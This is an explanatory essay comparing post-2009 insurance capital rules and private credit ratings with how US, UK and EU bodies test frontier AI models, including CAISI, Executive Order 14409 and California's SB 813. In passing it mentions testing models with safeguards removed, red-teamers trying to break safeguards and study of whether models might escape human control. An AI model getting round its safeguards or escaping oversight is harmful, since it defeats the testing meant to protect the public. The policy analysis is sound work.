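The states regulate American insurers and coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Until 2009 the NAIC's capital rules sorted bonds into six classes by credit rating, and a life insurer's charge ranged from 0.4% of book value for the safest class to 30% for the riskiest.

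The mass downgrades of mortgage securities threatened to raise life insurers' capital charges on them from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion, according to NAIC (2024). Insurers complained that the ratings were now too harsh, and the complaint was reasonable for senior tranches that would still repay nearly everything. A tranche rated CCC could have a projected loss of only 1% and still carry a capital charge of 23% (*NAIC Ratings Gain Importance*, Asset Securitization Report).

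In the autumn of 2009 the NAIC invited bids to assess about 18,000 securities backed by home loans. It narrowed more than 20 bidders down to four, compared how they valued individual securities, and chose PIMCO, one of the largest bond investors in the world. In 2010 it hired BlackRock, another very large investor, to assess securities backed by commercial mortgages. BlackRock also took over the home-loan securities in 2016.

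Because the NAIC paid PIMCO, issuers could not choose the assessor or threaten to go elsewhere. PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reported that the NAIC did not disclose what PIMCO charged. PIMCO belonged to the German insurer Allianz, so it was not a complete outsider to the insurance industry.

The firm's task is to estimate how much principal each security will lose in several scenarios for the economy and property prices. There were five at first. The NAIC controls the scenarios, and it gave the middle one a probability of 50%, those on either side 22.5% each, and the two extremes 2.5% each. Suppose a $100 security would lose $28 in the middle scenario, $15 or $45 in the ones next to it, and $10 or $90 in the extremes. Leaving out the discounting of future losses, the expected loss is:

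0.5 × 28 + 0.225 × (15 + 45) + 0.025 × (10 + 90) = $30

The NAIC would then treat the security as worth $70, which it calls the intrinsic value. An insurer needs capital roughly equal to the difference between the value in its own books and the intrinsic value. An insurer that still carried the security at $100 would need about $30. An insurer that had written it down to $70 would need only the minimum charge of 0.4%, or 28 cents. Under the old system, the same insurer would have needed 30% of $70, or $21, if the security's rating put it in the riskiest class.

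The NAIC wanted to avoid penalising insurers twice for the same loss, since a write-down had already reduced their capital by $30. But the $70 is an average. In the two bad scenarios, which have a combined probability of 25%, the security repays $55 or $10, and the insurer has 28 cents of capital to cover a further loss of $15 or $60.

Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, pointed out that such a small cushion is adequate only if an insurer holds many securities whose losses are independent. The failure of the CDOs had just shown that losses on mortgage securities are not independent. The new capital rule therefore depended on much the same mistake about default correlation as the ratings it replaced.

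### Less capital and riskier holdings

Accounting rules had already forced insurers to write most of their mortgage securities down to market prices. The intrinsic values from PIMCO and BlackRock were usually a little higher than those prices, so most securities needed almost no capital. By 2012, insurers had to hold $3.73 billion against mortgage securities, compared with $19.36 billion if the NAIC had kept using ratings. MetLife and the Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association together saved $3 billion. In a separate study, Kathleen Weiss Hanley and Stanislava Nikolova put the industry's savings at $17.6 billion, according to Ellul's summary in *Paper Spotlight*.

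The capital classes also became worse at separating safe securities from risky ones. Becker and Opp found that more than 10% of the home-loan securities in the safest class defaulted within three years. Under the old system the figure would have been below 1%.

Insurers responded to the lower charges. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) tracked their holdings from 2005 to 2015. Junk-rated securities rose from 22% of insurers' mortgage securities in 2009, after the downgrades, to 34% in 2015. The junk-rated share of their other rated bonds, for which the NAIC still used ratings, stayed at about 5% throughout.

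Most of this increase came from insurers keeping securities they already owned instead of selling them. After the reform, life insurers were 2.2 percentage points less likely to sell a mortgage security in response to a downgrade from investment grade to junk, a drop equal to about a sixth of the average likelihood of a sale. They continued to sell other kinds of bonds after downgrades as before.

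The crisis might have changed how insurers felt about mortgage securities, so Becker and colleagues also compared securities on either side of the steps in the capital rule. A life insurer's charge jumps from 1.3% to 4.6% when the gap between book value and intrinsic value passes 2.95% of book value. A security just above that line is hardly riskier than one just below it, but life insurers were 3.4 percentage points more likely to sell it. This is strong evidence that they were reacting to the capital charge.

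The low charges also applied to new securities. Becker and Opp reported that 94% of the newly issued mortgage securities insurers bought in 2010 were investment grade, but only 47% were in 2011. Insurers' purchases of new corporate bonds hardly changed. The shift could partly reflect what banks were selling, but insurers also bought a larger share of each junk-rated mortgage issue than before, replacing other investors. The amounts were small compared with insurers' whole portfolios because banks issued few mortgage securities in those years.

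The reform did help prevent forced sales. If insurers had needed billions in extra capital in 2009, many would have had to sell mortgage securities into a market with few buyers, as other investors had done after the first downgrades. Prices later recovered strongly, so insurers that kept the securities probably did better than if they had sold. Temporary relief for existing holdings would have been enough to prevent these sales, but the NAIC made the relief permanent and extended it to new purchases.

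Becker and colleagues suggested two explanations, which could both be true. Regulators may have wanted to protect insurers from failure in a crisis, or large insurers may have influenced the rule. Large life insurers gained the most, but they owned the most mortgage securities, so they would also have gained from a rescue they had not influenced.

### What changed when issuers stopped paying

PIMCO and BlackRock also had a conflict of interest, because they traded the kinds of securities they assessed. A low loss estimate could raise a security's price just before they sold it. Becker and Opp compared the estimates with the firms' holdings and later trades and found no sign that either firm had used its estimates this way. The estimates were slightly more favourable for securities that insurers held in large amounts, though the pattern was weak and could have an innocent explanation.

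PIMCO's estimates were no better than ratings at predicting which securities would default. For home-loan securities, a typical difference in PIMCO's estimate (one standard deviation) was associated with a 9-percentage-point increase in the chance of default within three years, compared with 26 points for a similar difference in ratings. This test favours the agencies somewhat, because Becker and Opp inferred defaults from later ratings. When they used recorded losses up to 2012, PIMCO's estimates did better than ratings. It seems likely that public payment removed an incentive to rate securities too favourably without producing a clearly more accurate assessment.

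Insurers still benefited from a lenient result because the law tied their capital requirements to it. Most of the leniency came from the formula that the NAIC used to turn loss estimates into capital requirements, and much less came from the estimates, so a perfectly honest assessor would not have prevented it. Matti Peltonen of the New York State Insurance Department welcomed the change because regulators now "control the assumptions", according to Asset Securitization Report's *NAIC Applies Modeling Approach to CMBS, Unlikely for Other ABS*. That control lets regulators demand more capital if they are cautious, or less if the industry puts pressure on them.

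Each type of security had only one assessor, so there was no second official estimate that might have exposed a mistake. If PIMCO had been as wrong about house prices in 2009 as the agencies were in 2006, every insurer would have held too little capital at the same time. Because house prices recovered, nobody has seen how the arrangement would perform if the assessor badly underestimated losses.

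### Private ratings and the return of rating shopping

For corporate bonds and most other debt, the NAIC kept using ratings, and in 2021 it tied capital requirements to them more closely. The old rules grouped bonds into six classes, which encouraged insurers to buy the riskiest bonds in each class, since an A− bond needed no more capital than a triple-A one. The new rules have 20 classes. The capital charge fell from 0.39% to 0.16% for a triple-A bond and rose from 0.39% to 1.02% for an A− bond.

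The finer scale made a generous rating more valuable. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of life insurers' bonds with private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors, rose from about 5% at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024. The share rose more at the insurers that would have faced the largest increases in capital charges under the 2021 rules, especially those short of capital.

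Gschossmann and colleagues also compared bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter. The privately rated bonds had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower than the publicly rated ones. Privately rated bonds also paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, so investors evidently considered them riskier or harder to sell. After adjusting for the inflated ratings, the researchers concluded that the 2021 reform reduced the risk of the affected insurers' bonds by only about half as much as it appeared to.

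Smaller agencies issue most of these ratings. They rated some 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from about 2,000 in 2019, while the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 in both years, according to International Monetary Fund figures in Institutional Investor. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give favourable ratings (Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues, *The transformation of the life insurance industry*, 2025; Financial Times, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, 2025). In 2024, insurers linked to private equity firms relied on private ratings for about a quarter of their investments.

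Unlike most buyers of triple-A mortgage securities before 2008, an insurer that buys a privately rated bond may know the rating is generous and want the bond for that reason. If the insurer then holds too little capital, the risk falls on its policyholders, who never see the rating.

Researchers disagree about how much private ratings understate risk. Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated debt with the same grade, The Royal Gazette reported. The loss rates were still below 1%, but those were fairly good years for borrowers. They estimated that removing the gap would require up to $4.5 billion more capital a year, according to Institutional Investor, which is modest for an industry with $481 billion of privately rated holdings. In *Private Credit*, the rating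 agency KBRA disputed the study's methods and its interpretation of the evidence, but KBRA sells private ratings and so has an interest in the question.

Drexler and Polacek (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, offer a less alarming explanation in *Market Knows Best*. They estimated that privately rated bonds carry extra risk worth three rating notches, but attributed a substantial part of it to the difficulty of selling the bonds rather than to hidden default risk. That difficulty matters less to a life insurer, which can often hold a bond until it matures, unless many customers withdraw their money at once. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (2026) likewise reported that insurers with more private debt were not financially weaker than others. But most of the growth in private ratings has come since 2018, and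 no long credit slump has tested them in that time. The ratings of subprime securities also looked reliable before house prices fell.

In June 2024, the NAIC warned that private ratings might be inflated, but it withdrew its report in May 2025 amid disputes among the rating agencies. In 2026, proposals for new insurance capital rules included a more structured regime for private letter ratings, according to Insurance Business' *Global capital revamp puts complex assets and FundedRe in regulators' sights*.

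## Who tests frontier AI models for governments, and what depends on the result?

As of December 2026, no single assessor decides for everyone whether a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) is safe enough to release. Public bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union can examine these models, and developers also run their own tests. When American insurance regulators hired PIMCO to estimate losses, they used a formula to turn each estimate into a capital requirement. Most government tests of AI models have no such formula, so a developer doesn't automatically lose anything if its model does badly.

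### What CAISI can examine

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it examine their models. In May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. This made five participating developers, not including Meta.

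Under these agreements, CAISI can examine a model before and after its public release. Developers frequently provide versions with weakened safeguards or none. Suppose testers ask a model 100 difficult questions about making a chemical weapon. The public version answers two correctly and refuses the rest, while the version without safeguards answers 70 correctly. The first result alone would suggest that the model can't answer most of the questions. The second shows that it can, and that the public's safety depends almost entirely on safeguards that someone may find a way around.

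The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not yet seen. Tom's Hardware listed hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons as CAISI's main subjects. Some tests come from outside CAISI. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* (2026).

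According to NIST's announcement, the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and help the government understand what the models can do. The announcement does not mention passing or failing. A developer that gets a worrying result can fix the model, delay it or release it anyway, and CAISI has no power of its own to stop the release.

Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis. It also had three leaders in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was director for four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST then took over as acting director. A November Associated Press story published in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put its budget at $10 million a year. By then the government had renamed it again,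 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most sources on its work still call it CAISI.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump gave part of the testing to a different agency. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, directed officials to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether a model qualifies, though he must consult several other officials.

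The order also called for a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure, for example, can find and fix weaknesses in their systems early.

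The 30 days lead up to the date a developer gives its partners a model, not the date of public release. If the developer planned to do that on March 31, the government could have the model from March 1. The order sets no date for the public release, which could come very soon after the partners get access or weeks later.

A designation means that a model is very good at tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe in general. A model that is poor at hacking but gives dangerous help with a biological weapon would fall outside the order. The NSA's benchmark therefore overlaps with CAISI's work on hacking but can't replace its work on biology and chemistry.

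A White House official told reporters that officials had finished the framework by their August deadline and that discussions about next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The law firm Ropes & Gray thought it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, would make the final decision. It warned that foreign developers might hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency. If they hold back, the NSA's list will consist mostly of American models and be a less useful guide to the world's most capable models.

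### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, tests models for many of the same dangers as CAISI. It also studies whether models might escape human control, and its staff try to break developers' safeguards. It has no legal power to demand a model or forbid a release, so it too depends on developers' cooperation. CAISI's $10 million in funding is about one-eighth of the institute's budget, according to the Associated Press story.

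In late 2024 the two institutes, which also work separately, jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A developer that cooperates with both gets a second opinion from testers who answer to a different government, but neither government has promised to accept the other's findings.

The European Union's AI Act sets legal rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

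The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

That model is above the threshold. Trained on 8 trillion tokens, it would be at 0.96 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold, although the two models might be about equally dangerous. The Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it that does.

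The European Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model or its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

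These powers are far stronger than those of CAISI or the British institute. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and a decision to withdraw a model in Europe does not bind anyone in the United States.

### Four tests for hard-wiring

Credit ratings did the most damage where regulators had written them into law, so that the grade itself granted a permission or a benefit. These rules were powerful because they named the assessors, attached a legal benefit to a high grade, used sharp cut-offs, and gave investors less reason to judge for themselves.

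The table applies the same four tests to the main arrangements for AI.

| Arrangement | Does a rule name the assessor? | Does a good result bring a legal benefit? | Is there a sharp cut-off? | Does it discourage users from judging for themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rules before 2008 | Yes, the recognised agencies | Yes | Yes | Often |
| CAISI agreements | Only the agreements do | No | None announced | No |
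| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, the NSA director | No | Yes | Not directly |
| EU AI Act | Yes, the Commission | Only for following a standard or code | Yes, but developers can contest it | No |
| California's SB 813 | It provides for official auditors | None in the official summary | None in the official summary | No |

The order has two of the four features, a named assessor and a cut-off, but lacks the most important one. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit enforceable against the government. A developer therefore does not need a test result to release its model, and cannot use one to claim permission for anything.

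The order's grade also differs from a credit rating in what a high result means. A triple-A indicated to investors that a security was safe, but the NSA's designation identifies a model with powerful capabilities. A developer that wants to avoid extra attention has a reason to score just below the threshold. One that sells tools for defending computer networks may want to score above it, because the designation would be official evidence that its model is among the best. Pressure on the NSA would therefore be harder to predict than pressure on the rating agencies, whose clients nearly always wanted the higher grade.

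On the fourth test, the order does not require anyone to stop judging models for themselves, but it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A small hospital can't evaluate such a model, just as many foreign banks couldn't evaluate American mortgages. It would probably take the government's involvement as a sign of quality, even though the benchmark measures skill at hacking, not whether the model is safe to run on a hospital's computers.

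The European rules go furthest towards giving an assessment legal force, but mainly when the assessment is unfavourable. The Commission can order a model's withdrawal if it finds a serious risk, but a developer whose model shows no such risk gains no permanent permission and must keep testing the model itself.

The Act's one real legal benefit is that a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. Until such standards exist, developers can use an approved code of practice to show compliance. The benefit depends on following a procedure, not on getting a good grade for a particular model. It could still lead many developers to use the same methods, because those that depart from the standard must prove compliance in some other way.

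### Official auditors in the states

California came close to giving AI assessments the kind of legal value that credit ratings had. The original version of Senate Bill 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. If someone sued a developer for an injury or property damage, and the model had been certified when the harm occurred, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The plaintiff could have challenged that presumption.

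Such a certificate can be valuable to a developer even if the certifier learns nothing about the model. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of owing $5 billion in damages, an expected cost of $50 million. If the presumption halves its chance of losing in court, certification is worth $25 million to the developer, whether or not it makes the model safer. In April 2025, the law firm Pillsbury described certification as a possible source of "legal protection and reputational advantage".

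The original bill therefore met all four tests. It provided for official certifiers, rewarded a good result, and divided models sharply into certified and uncertified ones. It also gave judges and juries a reason to defer to the certifier on the question they were supposed to decide.

The version that became law in September 2026 is much weaker. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must take steps by January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must convene working groups on standards and report to the legislature, and the designated organisations must submit annual reports. The summary of the final law includes no presumption of reasonable care or other protection for a developer that gets a good assessment.

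The companion measure, Assembly Bill 1405, concerns the registration of AI auditors. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the summary of the final version no longer includes that condition. According to a California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft, an independent verification organization would be an AI auditor with a special designation from the state. A covered audit would either check whether a model complied with state law or assess it against "an advanced safety standard".

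Official recognition can matter later even if it brings no benefit at first. The SEC created the NRSRO status for a single rule about brokers' capital, and many other rules later relied on it. Once California has a list of approved AI auditors, later legislators could easily add a clause saying that a model approved by one of them qualifies for a state contract or a defence in court. They would not need to reconsider whether those auditors deserved such power.

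A legal duty to have an audit, as in Illinois's SB 315, guarantees business for auditors, much as the bond rules of the 1930s did for rating agencies. It does not by itself make a favourable audit valuable. The danger grows if the law also protects developers that do well, because a lenient auditor can then sell that protection. Without that protection, audits could still be cheap and superficial, but a court or a customer would remain free to ignore them.

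### How a voluntary test can become binding

Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". The history of credit ratings supports this, since bank examiners used ratings before any formal rule referred to them. The five developers' agreements with CAISI could also become de facto standards in several ways, none of which requires a licensing law.

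Government purchasing is probably the shortest route to making CAISI's tests commercially important. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI began working in 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. If agencies decided to buy only models that CAISI had tested, a developer could still release an untested model but would lose a large customer. Companies that sell to the government might then avoid untested models too. Ropes & Gray cited California's new certification framework for companies that sell AI to the state as an example of how a purchasing rule can influence a wider market.

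There is a good argument for such a rule, since a government should know what it is buying. Its effect depends largely on whether the agency treats the test as a minimum and also makes its own checks, or treats a good result as enough. National banks that consult bond ratings must now make their own checks too.

Regulators could also use test results under existing laws. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told them to explore this, according to Tom's Hardware. A bank supervisor might ask whether CAISI had examined the model that a bank uses to detect fraud. After a few such questions, banks would probably prefer models that CAISI had examined, even if no rule required it.

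Insurance could have the same effect through private contracts. Suppose insurers charge a developer $5 million a year to cover claims involving a model, but $2 million if CAISI has tested it. The $3 million difference would work much like the lower capital requirement for a triple-A security. On a budget of $10 million a year, CAISI could not test every developer's models, so a small company might pay the higher premium because CAISI had no time to test its model.

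Insurers could commission their own tests instead of basing their prices on CAISI's result. They have a reason to do so because they pay when something goes wrong, much as bond insurers once analysed mortgage securities for themselves. Their tests would add a second opinion, whereas pricing from CAISI's result alone would increase the losses caused by its mistakes.

CAISI testing can also matter in negligence lawsuits, where the plaintiff usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If nearly every large developer has CAISI test its models, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask why the defendant did not. A developer that did take part can cite the test as evidence of care, even without a law such as the first version of SB 813.

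American courts have not always accepted common practice as a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer could have its model tested in the usual way and still be liable for ignoring a danger that the usual tests did not cover. A statutory presumption would make that argument harder to win, so its removal from SB 813 matters.

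The order's system of trusted partners creates a more direct incentive. These partners receive a powerful model before their competitors do, and the developer gets early customers chosen with the government's help. Ropes & Gray thought this could create a tier of companies with preferential access. A developer can legally stay outside the framework, but banks and electricity companies may prefer suppliers whose models arrive through the official channel. Because the benefit comes from taking part rather than from a good score, developers have a stronger reason to submit their models than to press for a particular result.

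The AI industry might write binding rules for itself. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump created in October 2026. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow leading companies to form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already work under such an organisation, which writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them. If an AI equivalent required one particular test, that test could become nearly compulsory for the whole industry without a vote in Congress.

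### When a result has no consequence

A test may have too little influence if its result has no consequences, although building it into regulation can give it too much. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several gaps the order's voluntary design could leave. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. A developer could also cooperate fully, learn that its model is dangerous and release it anyway because a rival is about to release something similar.

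The American government can do something about a bad result. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials were evidently able to restrict a particular model without a general licensing system.

This makes section 3(c) less reassuring to developers. The order does not create a licence, but a developer that shows the government a very capable model may reasonably wonder whether officials will restrict the model by other means. That could discourage participation, particularly if nobody has announced which results would lead to a restriction. With a published rule, developers would at least know in advance what would happen, though they could also design their models to get around it.

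Developers have their own reasons to act on a bad result. They may face lawsuits, lose customers or attract stricter laws if a model causes harm. Clayton said in October that a company is responsible if its product hacks a government or private website (MeriTalk, 2026). These incentives are weakest for the dangers that matter most to government testers. For example, a company cannot pay for all the harm from a major biological attack, so the threat of a lawsuit is not a strong enough reason for caution.

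Car safety ratings are an alternative to both a licence and a private report. The Associated Press story contrasted AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars carrying dummies into walls and publishes the results. The agency gives cars up to five stars for crash protection, but a manufacturer can legally sell a car with a poor score if the car meets separate minimum standards. Buyers can therefore decide for themselves how much the stars matter. This approach is harder to copy for AI models because car buyers bear much of the risk of a bad design, while strangers may bear most of the risk of a model that helps someone build a weapon.

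Another possibility is to attach consequences only to bad results. A serious finding could oblige a developer to fix the model and have it retested, while a good finding would bring no protection in court and no exemption from other duties. The European rules are fairly close to this. Developers would still want to avoid bad findings and might put pressure on the tester. But nobody would have a legal reason to treat a good result as proof of safety, and a mistaken good result would be less likely to stop insurers, customers and courts from asking further questions.

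American policy could change soon. The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until the middle of February 2027, to make recommendations. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, though MeriTalk reported that it was considering mandatory incident reporting. Six AI companies signed an accord in September that includes a promise to hire external auditors, and the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026).

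Congress could go further and require tests before release, as some bills and drafts already propose. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counted at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican members of the House to override a presidential veto. Wiblin, who favours strong rules, thought enough votes to override a veto would be hard to get. He thought narrower measures, or clauses in larger bills that Congress has to pass, had a better chance. Such a clause could be enough to make a test a legal requirement.

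## Can a government testing body have a conflict of interest like the agencies'?

The risk of losing a bank's fee probably made S&P's and Moody's ratings too generous. CAISI doesn't face that risk, because taxpayers provide its $10 million a year whether a model does well or badly. But a public tester can still depend on developers for things other than money, and it also depends on the politicians who oversee it.

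### Access that developers can withdraw

CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so each developer decides whether CAISI will see its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outside assessor that wants to examine future models may avoid findings or disclosures that would upset the developer. Companies in other industries can put similar pressure on their auditors, but mandatory audits and standard contracts partly protect those auditors.

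A rating agency that lost a client lost income, whereas a public tester that loses access to a developer's models keeps its budget but has less to test. The pressure to keep access may be harder to resist, because the reason for giving in can be honourable. Suppose CAISI finds a moderately worrying weakness in a model and expects the developer's next model to be far more dangerous. Its staff could reasonably decide to say little now so that they can examine the next one. If they reason the same way each time, the public never hears about any of the weaknesses.

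Brundage and colleagues described a likely pressure but gave no example of a government tester softening a finding because of it. The pressure should also be weaker in the European Union, because the Commission can demand access to a model.

### Staff who come from the companies

Probably only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier models, according to Brundage and colleagues. Many others with the right skills work for developers, so a government tester will often have to hire from the companies it examines, as CAISI did with Collin Burns.

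Examiners who used to work at a developer may trust old colleagues too readily, and those who hope for a job at one may not want to offend it. Some may also own part of the company they test, because many experts hold shares in frontier developers, and shares in private companies are hard to sell at short notice.

For private audits, Brundage and colleagues recommended that lead auditors not directly own shares in the company they examine. They also proposed waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. A long waiting period could exclude too many of the people who understand the models, so they suggested letting a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. A government tester could adopt the same rules.

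### A tester that also promotes the industry

When CAISI was renamed in 2025, its focus shifted from "safety" towards "innovation", Straight Arrow News reported in *Third AI leader out in a year*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

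These aims can conflict. If CAISI finds that an American model gives dangerous help with weapons, the finding serves security but may reduce its developer's sales. The United States has combined promotion with oversight before. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened its regulation.

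A promotional mandate could influence what CAISI publishes even if its tests are accurate. CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. According to a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd, its contributions include showing the public how these models compared with American ones and warning businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). Such warnings are useful. But if a tester published bad results for foreign models and kept bad results for American ones private, the comparison would mislead readers even if every test were honest, much as rating shopping misled investors.

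### Political superiors

Budd wrote his letter in June 2026 after the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. He asked the White House to let publication continue where possible. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that by November CAISI had still not resumed publishing research. Secrecy can be justified, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help criminals. But nobody outside the government can now check whether a political or commercial interest has influenced the findings.

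The removal of Burns shows how little protection CAISI's leaders have. He started work on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to people who spoke to the Washington Post (Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026)). They said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department told a different story, which Mitchell reported. It said it had chosen Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process and had decided to "move in a different direction". Both accounts agree that the administration replaced Burns within days. The department didn't say why it changed its mind, so the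 Post's explanation seems more likely, though its sources were anonymous.

If the Post was right, political pressure could distort AI tests in either direction, whereas fees mostly pushed credit ratings up. A tester that fears its political superiors might be lenient with a company they like and harsh with one they dislike.

The suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models in June, which the government justified on national security grounds, lasted nearly three weeks. Lutnick then lifted the restrictions and said the company had dealt with the government's concerns (NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*). Fall, then running CAISI, led talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express's *Who is Chris Fall?*. The official in charge of measuring dangerous capabilities was therefore also negotiating what would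 happen to a company whose models had them. This meant that an official with an interest in the outcome had authority over the testers, though it does not show that anyone changed a test result.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that CNA summarised in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

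Some critics feared that the White House would alter or tone down findings to help the technology industry. Others thought that CAISI might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen. Elected officials should probably decide what to do about a dangerous model, since they answer to voters. They have a weaker claim to control the testing, which is hard to protect when the same few people supervise both the tests and the decision.

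### What bank examiners show about public assessors

Bank supervision offers better evidence on bias in public assessors, because researchers have compared two government examiners of the same bank. In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-licensed banks. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank in trouble can't choose the gentler examiner. Both supervisors apply the same rules and grade each bank from 1 (the best) to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation to compare their grades.

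Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed those downgrades when their turn came. Banks also reported worse assets and lower profits under federal supervisors. The state supervisors' leniency seems to have done harm, because banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to the federal ones.

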